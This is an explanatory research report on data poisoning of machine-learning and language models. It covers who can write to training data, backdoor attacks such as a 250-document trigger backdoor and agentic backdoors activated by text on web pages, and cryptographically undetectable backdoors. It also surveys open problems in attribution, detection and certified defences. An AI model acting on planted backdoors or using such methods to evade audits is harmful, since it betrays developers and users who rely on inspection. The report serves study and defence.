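# Open problems in data poisoning research: tracing poison, finding it in web-scale data, and whether laboratory results hold in deployment

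## What data poisoning is and the three questions it leaves open

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour largely from examples, so a person who can write some of those examples can influence the model without access to the developer's computers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed.

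The main change since then has been in the data. As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, conventional computer security keeps outsiders out with firewalls and passwords, whereas the builders of large datasets let them in by collecting material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. The training text for GPT-6 Astra, a current language model, contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. Nobody can check that much text item by item.

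### Who can write to the training data

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. Pretraining uses a very large corpus to teach the model to predict text. Post-training, which is much smaller, then turns the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands on a computer).

A pretraining corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which programs fetch web pages in bulk. Some developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, and some run their own crawlers, such as GPTBot, listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. Describing the data for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data, over a collection period from March 2024 to July 2026. Anyone who can publish a web page, or post on someone else's, can therefore get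 text into a crawl by leaving it in place until a crawler collects it.

An automatic curation pipeline turns crawled pages into a training set. Software strips each page down to plain text, discards pages that are too short or too repetitive, keeps the wanted languages, scores what remains for quality and removes duplicates. Outsiders cannot add text at this point, but the pipeline determines whether text they added earlier reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from web page to training set by who controls each part. Site owners decide whether a page accepts text from strangers, crawler operators decide what to capture, and model developers decide what to filter out. Multiplying the chances of passing each step gives the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a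 web page ends up in the training set.

Besides the open web, Anthropic lists public and private datasets as sources of training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with synthetic data generated by other models and possibly user feedback, bug reports and data that users have allowed Anthropic to train on. Each of these gives more people some access to the training data: data suppliers, users and, indirectly, anyone who has influenced the model that generated the synthetic data.

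Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. People write many of these pairs. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically get them through crowdsourcing or from open-source contributors and find the contributions hard to vet.

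Preference training comes next. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one, so the people who compare answers are the people who can write to it. One method first trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, training makes this quantity small:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. If an annotator swaps the two labels, minimising this loss trains the reward model to score the worse answer higher, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, so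 a swapped pair affects the language model directly.

Reinforcement learning can also use tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. The data are the tasks, environments and checking programs, so the people who supply them have the access needed to poison the training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a complete small-scale pipeline, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

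Researchers disagree about how exposed post-training is to poisoning. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually privately curated and safe, and they confine their attacker to the pretraining corpus. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, assume instead that developers often get this data from third parties, cannot always verify it, and may face a different attacker at each stage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, think that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of attacks through the web. Much of the disagreement disappears once the attacker is specified. A hired annotator can poison a contractor's dataset without getting past a crawler or a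 web filter, but a stranger with a web page cannot reach that dataset at all. The assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants are called a threat model.

### A formal statement

Let D be the clean data, P the poison set and T = D ∪ P the data the developer actually trains on. Training searches for the model parameters θ that make a loss L (a measure of error on the training data) as small as possible:

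θ(T) = argmin_θ L(T, θ)

The attacker has a measure of success, A, which depends on how the finished model behaves on inputs of the attacker's choosing. From the poison sets that the threat model allows, the attacker wants the one that makes A largest:

max over P of A( θ(D ∪ P) )

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, and Goldblum and colleagues describe this as a two-level problem, because judging any candidate P requires solving an inner problem, which is training the model. Researchers have solved the inner problem exactly for simple classifiers, but they approximate it for neural networks. In their experiments on language models, Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues skip the outer search for the best P. Souly's group composed its poison by a fixed recipe, Hu's group had a language model write it, and both then trained models and measured A. The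 success rates they measured are therefore not the maximum in the formula, and an attacker who did search might do better under the same conditions.

The notation describes an attacker who adds examples, but in some threat models, such as the one Sanderson and colleagues use, the attacker replaces clean examples instead. Training on the same T can also produce different models θ(T), because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run. For this reason, Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 main pretraining configurations three times, for a total of 72 models.

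Different choices of A give different attacks. In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string or a situation. The first example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attackers' chosen class. A targeted error needs no trigger, because the attacker chooses in advance which input the model will get wrong. Goldblum and colleagues cite Venomave, an attack that makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit when a particular person says it. General degradation makes the model worse for everyone. For example, an attacker can fill spam with words common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it starts blocking legitimate mail.

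The boundaries between types of attack are loose for language models. Souly and colleagues' main attack makes a model produce gibberish only after a trigger, so it is a backdoor that degrades the model's output. Graf and colleagues bias a model towards one of two rival companies without using a trigger.

General degradation is the easiest of these to notice because it lowers the accuracy figures that developers already monitor. Backdoors leave those figures nearly unchanged, and an evaluation that doesn't include the trigger won't detect them. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

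### Neighbouring attacks

In prompt injection, an attacker also plants text, but in material the model reads while in use. For example, an assistant may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email it opens. An attacker can similarly plant text in a retrieval index. Many assistants search a collection of documents and paste the best matches into the prompt, so an attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers. NIST calls this "knowledge base poisoning" but classes it with prompt injection, because the attacker controls resources the model reads at run time, not the training data.

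Neither attack alters the model's parameters, so the influence normally stops once the operator removes the document, and a record of the prompt shows which text the model was given when it misbehaved. With data poisoning, deleting the original web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and no log connects an answer to the training documents behind it. An attacker can also combine the two by planting a backdoor in training and later placing the trigger on a page that an agent will read. Hu and colleagues test this combination. They also test triggers made of ordinary text that appears in the victim's own work, which require nothing from the attacker after training.

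### Counts, rates and scores

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The two can make the same attack look very different. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant their backdoor in models of every size they tried. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tested, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is about three times the rate for that largest model, but it comes to 500,000 tokens, nearly the same amount of text.

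The poisoning rate also depends on which examples are counted in the total. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a strong backdoor before preference training. The fine-tuning set has 24,500 examples, and 4,500 of them teach refusal, so the 90 poisoned examples are 0.37% of the whole set.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour. If t(x) is the input x with the trigger added, M the final model and B the set of outputs the attacker wants, then

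attack success rate = Pr[ M(t(x)) ∈ B ]

for x drawn at random from a test set. The figure means little without its companion, clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free tests in which the model behaves normally: a model that always misbehaves would have a perfect attack success rate. The scoring rule matters too. Hu and colleagues give their agent 32 tries at each prompt and count a success if any one of them contains the attacker's command, on the grounds that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. By that rule a model that produced the command in only 8% of tries, on every prompt alike, would score about 93%.

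Defenders need other measures, namely a detector's recall (the share of the poison it flags), precision (the share of flagged items that are poison) and false-positive rate (the share of clean items it flags). A web-scale corpus is a training set of hundreds of millions of documents or more, gathered mostly by crawling. Suppose one contains 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be respectable in most applications, would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 200,000 clean ones, so its precision would be 0.11%. For half of the flagged items to be poison, the false-positive rate would have to be roughly one in a million.

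### The three questions

Attribution starts from a behaviour the model shows. *If a model was trained on T and shows some behaviour, which documents could be removed from T so that a model trained on the rest would not show it?* This is a counterfactual question, so finding documents that resemble the behaviour does not answer it. Souly and colleagues' results show why it is hard to answer. In their experiments, 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor, while 250 and 500 both succeeded. If a model was poisoned with 500, deleting any one of them before retraining would almost certainly change nothing, and deleting half would probably leave the backdoor in place, although the 500 together are its whole cause. The question therefore has to be about sets of documents, and there are far too many sets to try. The direct test is to delete the suspected documents, retrain and see whether the behaviour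 disappears. Because each test requires a training run, researchers working on training data attribution look for ways to estimate how much particular examples contributed with less computation. One such method is influence functions, which use gradients to predict the effect of giving an example more or less weight.

In detection, the defender has no symptom to start from. *Given T, but not the trigger, the planted behaviour or the form of the poison, which documents did someone plant to change the model?* NIST says that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". One reason is that poison is rare, as the arithmetic above shows. Another is that the definition of poison includes the author's intention, which may not be visible in the text. Some of the documents that Hu and colleagues generated read like routine technical writing, and a sincere believer and a propagandist can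 post the same false claim word for word. A defender can also examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor, but this may reveal a problem without identifying the documents responsible.

The question of transfer is *which assumptions of the laboratory attacks hold for deployed models, and whether the attacks still work where those assumptions fail*. Hu and colleagues assume that their poison enters the corpus, and that it does so at random positions. Souly and colleagues insert theirs directly, and they trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. OpenAI reports "more than 10 trillion" for GPT-6 Astra, which is at least 38 times as many. That is the top bracket on the disclosure form, so outsiders cannot work out what poison rate a given number of documents would represent. Developers also change their filters and post-training from one model to the next, mostly without making the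 changes public.

Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits even when the work is flawless. Surveys of the literature or of practitioners can show which problems specialists consider unsolved, though the specialists may be wrong. A proof covers every attack that meets its premises, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For example, a certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. Whether a real training run meets the premises has to be checked empirically. Controlled experiments are the best evidence about causes, because the experimenters plant the poison and can train a clean model for comparison, but the results apply most directly to the models, corpora and attacks tested. Measurements of the data supply chain can show how often planted text reaches a training set, but not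 what a model would learn from it. A well-documented case from a deployed system would prove that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. However, people who report such cases seldom have the training data or a clean model for comparison, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered generates no report, so a short list of cases is weak evidence that few exist.

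## What surveys of the literature and of practitioners call unsolved

Several groups of specialists have listed the unsolved problems of data poisoning since 2020. None of the four surveys compared here lists attribution, and none treats finding poison in a web-scale corpus as a separate problem. Both omissions probably stem largely from the systems the specialists had in mind, so it matters when each list was written.

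Goldblum and colleagues released their survey in December 2020 and published a journal version in 2022. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), by Cinà, Grosse and eight colleagues, reviewed more than 100 papers, mostly on image classifiers, and appeared in a journal in 2023. Six of these ten researchers also wrote a shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), which reached print in 2024. All three first appeared before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

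Zhao and colleagues describe their 2025 review as the first systematic one on the poisoning of large language models, but they deliberately left out defences. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover 20 years of all kinds of attacks on machine learning, including poisoning. They screened 412 publications and ran their last search in March 2026.

### Problems that later experiments changed

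Computing cost stood high on the early lists. Goldblum and colleagues judged that the strongest attacks on networks trained from scratch were those that search for the best poison by tackling the two-level problem directly. They called bringing such attacks to industrial scale "a significant hurdle". To improve a poison set P, the attacker needs to know how the success measure A changes when P changes, and P affects A only through the trained parameters θ. Once training has settled at a minimum of the loss L, the answer is

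∇_P A = −(∇_P ∇_θ L) (∇²_θ L)⁻¹ ∇_θ A

The middle factor is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This matrix has one row and one column for every parameter, so it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers therefore approximate the inverse, but even the approximations take a lot of computation. Cinà and colleagues suggested treating each poisoned example as a setting for the attacker to tune and borrowing shortcuts from research on tuning a model's training settings, which poses the same two-level problem.

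Souly and colleagues later avoided this obstacle by using a fixed recipe that doesn't require the derivative. The obstacle now mainly limits attackers who need optimised poison, for instance to make a model misclassify one particular image using poisoned examples that all look correctly labelled.

The lists are also dated on whether a backdoor survives further training. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues reported that a backdoor in a pretrained model virtually disappeared if the victim then trained all the model's layers on clean data. Zhao and colleagues cite later work by Xu and others in which backdoors planted through instruction data persisted across several language tasks and resisted attempts to remove them. Zhao and colleagues still list survival through retraining and fine-tuning as unsolved, and in 2026 Hu and colleagues built a whole training pipeline to study it.

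Attackers' goals have widened too. According to Goldblum and colleagues, most attacks without a trigger aimed to misclassify one chosen image or to lower overall accuracy, and their designers implicitly assumed that the attacker knew the entire training set. Graf and colleagues instead planted a bias towards one of two rival companies. Zhao and colleagues ask about poison that arrives gradually as developers update a model. Sanderson and colleagues have since studied a related case, in which different attackers poison successive stages of post-training.

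### Problems that have hardly moved

In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues considered certified defences "still far from producing meaningful guarantees in realistic, large-scale settings". Tekeste and colleagues estimate that practical, scalable certified defences are still three to five years away, though their estimate covers attacks on trained models as well as poisoning.

Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model, resists poisoning much better in experiments than the theory guarantees. Goldblum and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantees are too pessimistic or the attacks in the experiments are too weak. If the attacks are too weak, the good results would not hold against a better attacker.

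The surveys also differ on whether effective poison has to look unusual. Cinà and colleagues explain the rationale for cleaning a training set before use: poisoned examples must differ from the rest, since otherwise they would not affect training. But Goldblum and colleagues list poison that does not look anomalous as an open problem, on which existing methods often fail. Both can be right, because an example can change what a model learns without standing out on any feature that a filter measures. If an attacker posted several hundred fluent, favourable reviews of one company, each would pass for a customer's opinion, and only their number and common origin would be unusual. A detector that scores documents one at a time would probably miss them.

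Researchers have also tested defences against a narrow set of attacks. Cinà and colleagues matched more than 70 defences with the attacks used to evaluate them and found that around fifty had been tested against backdoors with a patch trigger, a small fixed pattern stamped on an image. Only eleven had been tested against triggers that belong to the scene, such as glasses on a face, and none against correctly labelled poison optimised to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Only about one defence in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. These figures reflect what researchers found convenient to study, and there is no reason to think that attackers prefer patches.

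An adaptive attack, built to get past a particular defence, is a stricter test. Cinà and colleagues list four papers with such attacks. The three on backdoors all broke Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct triggers from a finished image classifier, but together they covered only a handful of other defences. It is also unclear how well these results apply to poison on the web. Goldblum and colleagues describe one attack that hides poison by shaping the model's internal representations during training, and they ask whether an attacker without access to the training process, such as a stranger who posts web pages, could do the same.

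### Attribution and web-scale detection on the lists

The table compares the four lists on this report's three questions and on two other problems that the surveys raise. "No" means only that a list does not name the problem. Goldblum and colleagues say that their list reflects their own interests and is not exhaustive.

| Problem | Goldblum and colleagues, 2020 | Cinà and colleagues, 2022 | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Tekeste and colleagues, 2026 |
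|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a behaviour to its training data | No | No | No | No |
| Finding poison in a web-scale corpus | In part: poison that looks normal, at any scale | In part: broader and better-tested defences | No | No |
| Whether attacks hold under realistic conditions | Yes | Yes | In part: transfer between models, survival of updates | Yes, for attacks in general |
| Scaling up | Attacks and defences | Attacks | Attacks | Defences |
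| Shared benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two surveys come closest to mentioning attribution when they discuss influence functions. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers used these to flag possibly mislabelled examples for a person to check. Both surveys cite a 2020 finding by Basu and others that the estimates fail to capture how deep networks depend on their data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that using influence functions on deep networks "remains an open challenge" for attackers. An investigator tracing a behaviour to the documents that caused it would face the same difficulty, but neither survey presents that as a research problem.

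Tekeste and colleagues advise companies to prepare to investigate and remedy attacks on AI systems as vigorously as they would any other cyberattack. Investigators of a poisoning attack would need some method of attribution, but developing one is not among the survey's research priorities.

A likely reason for the gap is that the earlier surveys deal mostly with classifiers whose training sets are small enough to clean or retrain on. A defender can also repair a model without learning which examples did the damage, for example by fine-tuning it on clean data. Both approaches are less suitable for large language models, because retraining costs far more and a developer who repairs one model without identifying the poison may train the next one on the same documents. Zhao and colleagues list no detection problem because they excluded defences.

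NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, with its warning about large corpora, is more direct about detection than any of the four.

### The call for standard benchmarks

The request for shared benchmarks appears on all four lists. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues knew of one benchmark that compared several attacks under standard settings, which showed that many were less effective than claimed when the victim's training set-up changed. In June 2022, Cinà and colleagues found a few software libraries and a large NIST collection of models labelled as poisoned or clean, but no coherent benchmark for defences. Zhao and colleagues still described the field as fragmented in 2025, with studies using different datasets and measures. A year later, Tekeste and colleagues made shared benchmarks and standard threat models a priority for the next one to two years.

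Researchers have repeated this request for more than five years, so they are evidently aware of the problem, and expense is probably part of what holds them back. Tekeste and colleagues cite RobustBench, which compares more than 80 kinds of classifier under one set of attacks, as a model. But RobustBench tests finished models on manipulated inputs, whereas a poisoning benchmark has to include training. Testing ten attacks against ten training-time defences, with three runs of each combination, would take 300 training runs. That is manageable for small image classifiers, but few laboratories could afford it for language models of realistic size.

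Zhao and colleagues propose four standard figures for benchmarks: an attack's success rate, its stealth, the loss of robustness it causes and the computing power it uses. All four describe how well an attack works. The stealth score comes closest to measuring detection, but it would not show whether a defender had identified the right documents. To measure this, a benchmark's organisers would need a corpus in which they knew every planted document, along with models trained with and without the poison. Without such a corpus, a detector's recall and precision cannot be compared across papers.

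### What practitioners report

Surveys of the literature often justify research on poisoning by pointing to industry. Cinà and colleagues cite two studies of practitioners for the claim that poisoning is the largest concern in deploying machine learning. In one of them, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues spoke to 28 organisations. In their tally of attacks, poisoning scored 10, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a trained model) scored 2, and adversarial examples in the physical world scored 0.

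The survey by Kumar and colleagues is weak support for the claims others have based on it. If each point stands for one organisation, just over a third chose poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues nonetheless write that organisations are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks. Kumar and colleagues also write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy. They suggest that poisoning drew attention because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from its users in 2016. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay as a sign that poisoning already happens and the survey as a sign that industry fears it, but these are not independent evidence if the fear came from Tay.

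All 28 organisations surveyed called the security of their AI systems important, but 22 of the 25 that answered the question about tools satisfactorily said they lacked the right ones to secure those systems. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff. One respondent said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Another used machine learning as a hosted service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A company in that position usually has no training corpus to search, so it depends on the provider to find any poison. The survey dates from February 2020, and the answers may well be different now that so many companies build on a few large language models.

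The other study is *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a quantitative survey led by Kathrin Grosse, who also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Cinà and colleagues also cite it for a stronger claim, that people already carry out poisoning attacks in practice. A questionnaire is weak evidence for this, because respondents can report only the attacks they noticed and may mistake ordinary bad data for sabotage. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, so the number of reported attacks is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the true number.

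Respondents' backgrounds add to the uncertainty. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study comparing the two groups, cites a 2023 study of why companies do not adopt defences, titled "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", and a 2021 study of practitioners' awareness, titled "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems". People who would describe themselves this way can explain why a company has no defences, but they are less able to judge whether anyone has poisoned its data.

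## What has been proved about detecting and resisting poison

Theorems about poisoning depend heavily on what the attacker controls, so a result that assumes the attacker is the company training the model may not apply to a stranger who posts web pages.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test would reveal this backdoor to the bank.

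One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and forging a signature is computationally infeasible. The company adds a small circuit to the classifier that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as before, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The construction does not hide the circuit, so an engineer who examined the network's weights might notice it.

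Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output. A malicious trainer draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret direction to any input reverses its classification. Detecting the backdoor would require telling the two distributions apart, which is at least as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

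The company did not alter the training data in either case, so searching the data would not reveal the backdoor. It had to write the weights or choose the random numbers. A person who only adds documents can do neither, and has to plant the backdoor through ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted this way "likely fail to be undetectable", but they infer this from existing defences and do not prove it.

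*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that in some cases a defender can reconstruct the rule for which inputs activate a backdoor. If poisoned examples teach a model this rule and the rule is efficiently learnable, then under the theorem's assumptions the defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. The attacker therefore lacks the advantage that a secret key would give. If a share η of the defender's labels is wrong, the number of examples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², so 40% wrong labels would mean 25 times as many examples. However, the defender needs labelled examples, and a developer with an unlabelled crawl would first have to find some, which is much of the detection problem.

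Researchers have since extended the results on malicious trainers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original proof for visible weights does not cover pretrained models, because their weights follow no known random distribution. It also notes that a later method for arbitrary networks relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deeper networks, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

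A company that downloads a model from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. Adding random noise to copies of an input and averaging the model's answers neutralises a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the change to the input that activates the backdoor.

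### Poison that looks like ordinary data

An attacker who can only add data may still be hard to detect because the pattern they plant could also occur naturally, a reason unrelated to cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" whenever a picture of something else included a hat. An innocent collection might also contain many cats in hats. ImageNet already has a similar pattern that nobody planted, so adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball".

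A detector that receives only the dataset must return the same result for identical datasets. If the same unusual pictures and labels could have come from either an attacker or an honest photographer, the detector will be wrong in one of those cases. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the attack or the clean data, though they argue this from examples and don't offer a formal impossibility theorem. They also found that existing defences make such assumptions, for instance that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model. Attackers who know the assumption can design poison that violates it.

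Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature φ is any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average output of models on examples with the feature when exactly k of their training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor does not work without poison and works well with all p poisoned examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at a chosen fraction of p, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that p examples share. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

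To build a detector, they trained 100,000 classifiers for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They estimated how including each training image changed the output on every other image, then looked for the group of images that reinforced one another most. If the strength assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate, that group is provably the poisoned set. Finding it exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

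The approximation worked well in all eight experiments. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by roughly two to three percentage points. But in the experiments with 1.5% poison, the procedure removed 10% of the images, so at least 85% of those it removed were clean.

The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Each random half of the images contained so many poisoned ones that adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The same redundancy complicates attribution. Training on 30% of the images instead of half solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by measuring the backdoor's strength, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

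A defender could instead assume access to some data known to be clean. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a test that needs such data and has a proven limit on how often it misses poison. How much clean data the test needs is an open question. For a web crawl, pages saved before the attack would work, but the defender would have to know when the attack began. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of individual poisoned examples, but only when the trigger meets certain conditions.

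Judging examples individually is also unreliable because the harm a document does depends partly on the rest of the corpus. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set could fail to plant a backdoor when they fine-tuned a model on it alone, yet succeed when they mixed in clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general.

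### Partition and vote

Certified defences limit the effect that a given number of poisoned documents can have, without trying to identify them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each training example into a number, to assign each example to one of k partitions. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves the others. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition and takes the answer with the most votes.

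Suppose that answer a gets n(a) votes and the runner-up b gets n(b). An inserted example reaches one partition and can change at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from a to b, which reduces the margin by two. After r insertions,

new margin ≥ n(a) − n(b) − 2r

and the answer cannot change as long as 2r is less than the original margin. With 1,000 partitions and a vote of 650 to 350, the margin is 300. After 149 insertions, a still wins by at least 501 to 499. A further insertion could produce a tie, so the certificate is 150 if the tie-breaking rule favours a and 149 if it favours b. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different partitions, so the same vote certifies only about 75 rewrites.

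This proof holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the training set already contained some. Deleting any 149 examples and retraining would not change the model's answer, so the certificate partly resolves the attribution question by ruling out dependence on any set that small. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers inputs containing a trigger, provided the trigger would not have worked on a model trained without poison.

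Larger certificates reduce accuracy. A certificate can never exceed k/2, so a large one needs many partitions, which leaves each classifier very little data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

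| Dataset | Partitions | Average images per partition | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A classifier can learn digits from 20 examples but needs more for CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to calculate how much label poisoning an ensemble can withstand. The trade-off remains severe where data are scarce.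 *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items. Defending labels and links together allowed only about ten partitions and gave almost no usable protection against even one poisoned label or link.

The numbers are worse for pretraining. Certifying an answer against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would take about 1,670 partitions, assuming the same 65–35 split of votes. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among them, each model would train on 6 billion, about a fortieth of what Souly's group used for their largest model. The total training text would not increase, but the developer would have to run all 1,670 weak models to produce each token of an answer.

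Khaddaj and colleagues object that many features a model needs appear in only a few examples, a problem that more computing power would not remove. If no set of 250 documents can change a model's answer, then 250 accurate documents about a rare disease can't change it either.

Fine-tuning is more manageable, because the separate models can all start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In text generation, unlike classification, changing one word alters the input for every later word. Ghitu and Wicker also wanted to ignore harmless rewording, so they calculated how many examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. In this experiment, they counted every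 valid tool call other than the model's own as harmful.

For the median test case, the answer was at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The combined model chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove the delay. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the pretraining corpus would be present in all 500 models, which could then all vote for the attacker's answer.

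Guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker used 20 partitions. With the basic voting method, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of a response if one example was changed, and less than one token if nine were. Voting still helped in practice against far more poison than the proofs cover. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% with voting.

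### How much poison any defence could tolerate

A better defence might avoid these drawbacks, but there may be a limit to how much poison any defence can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Under this conjecture, if a question takes 10,000 examples to learn and the constant is near one, a defence could tolerate at most about 20,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 200 million.

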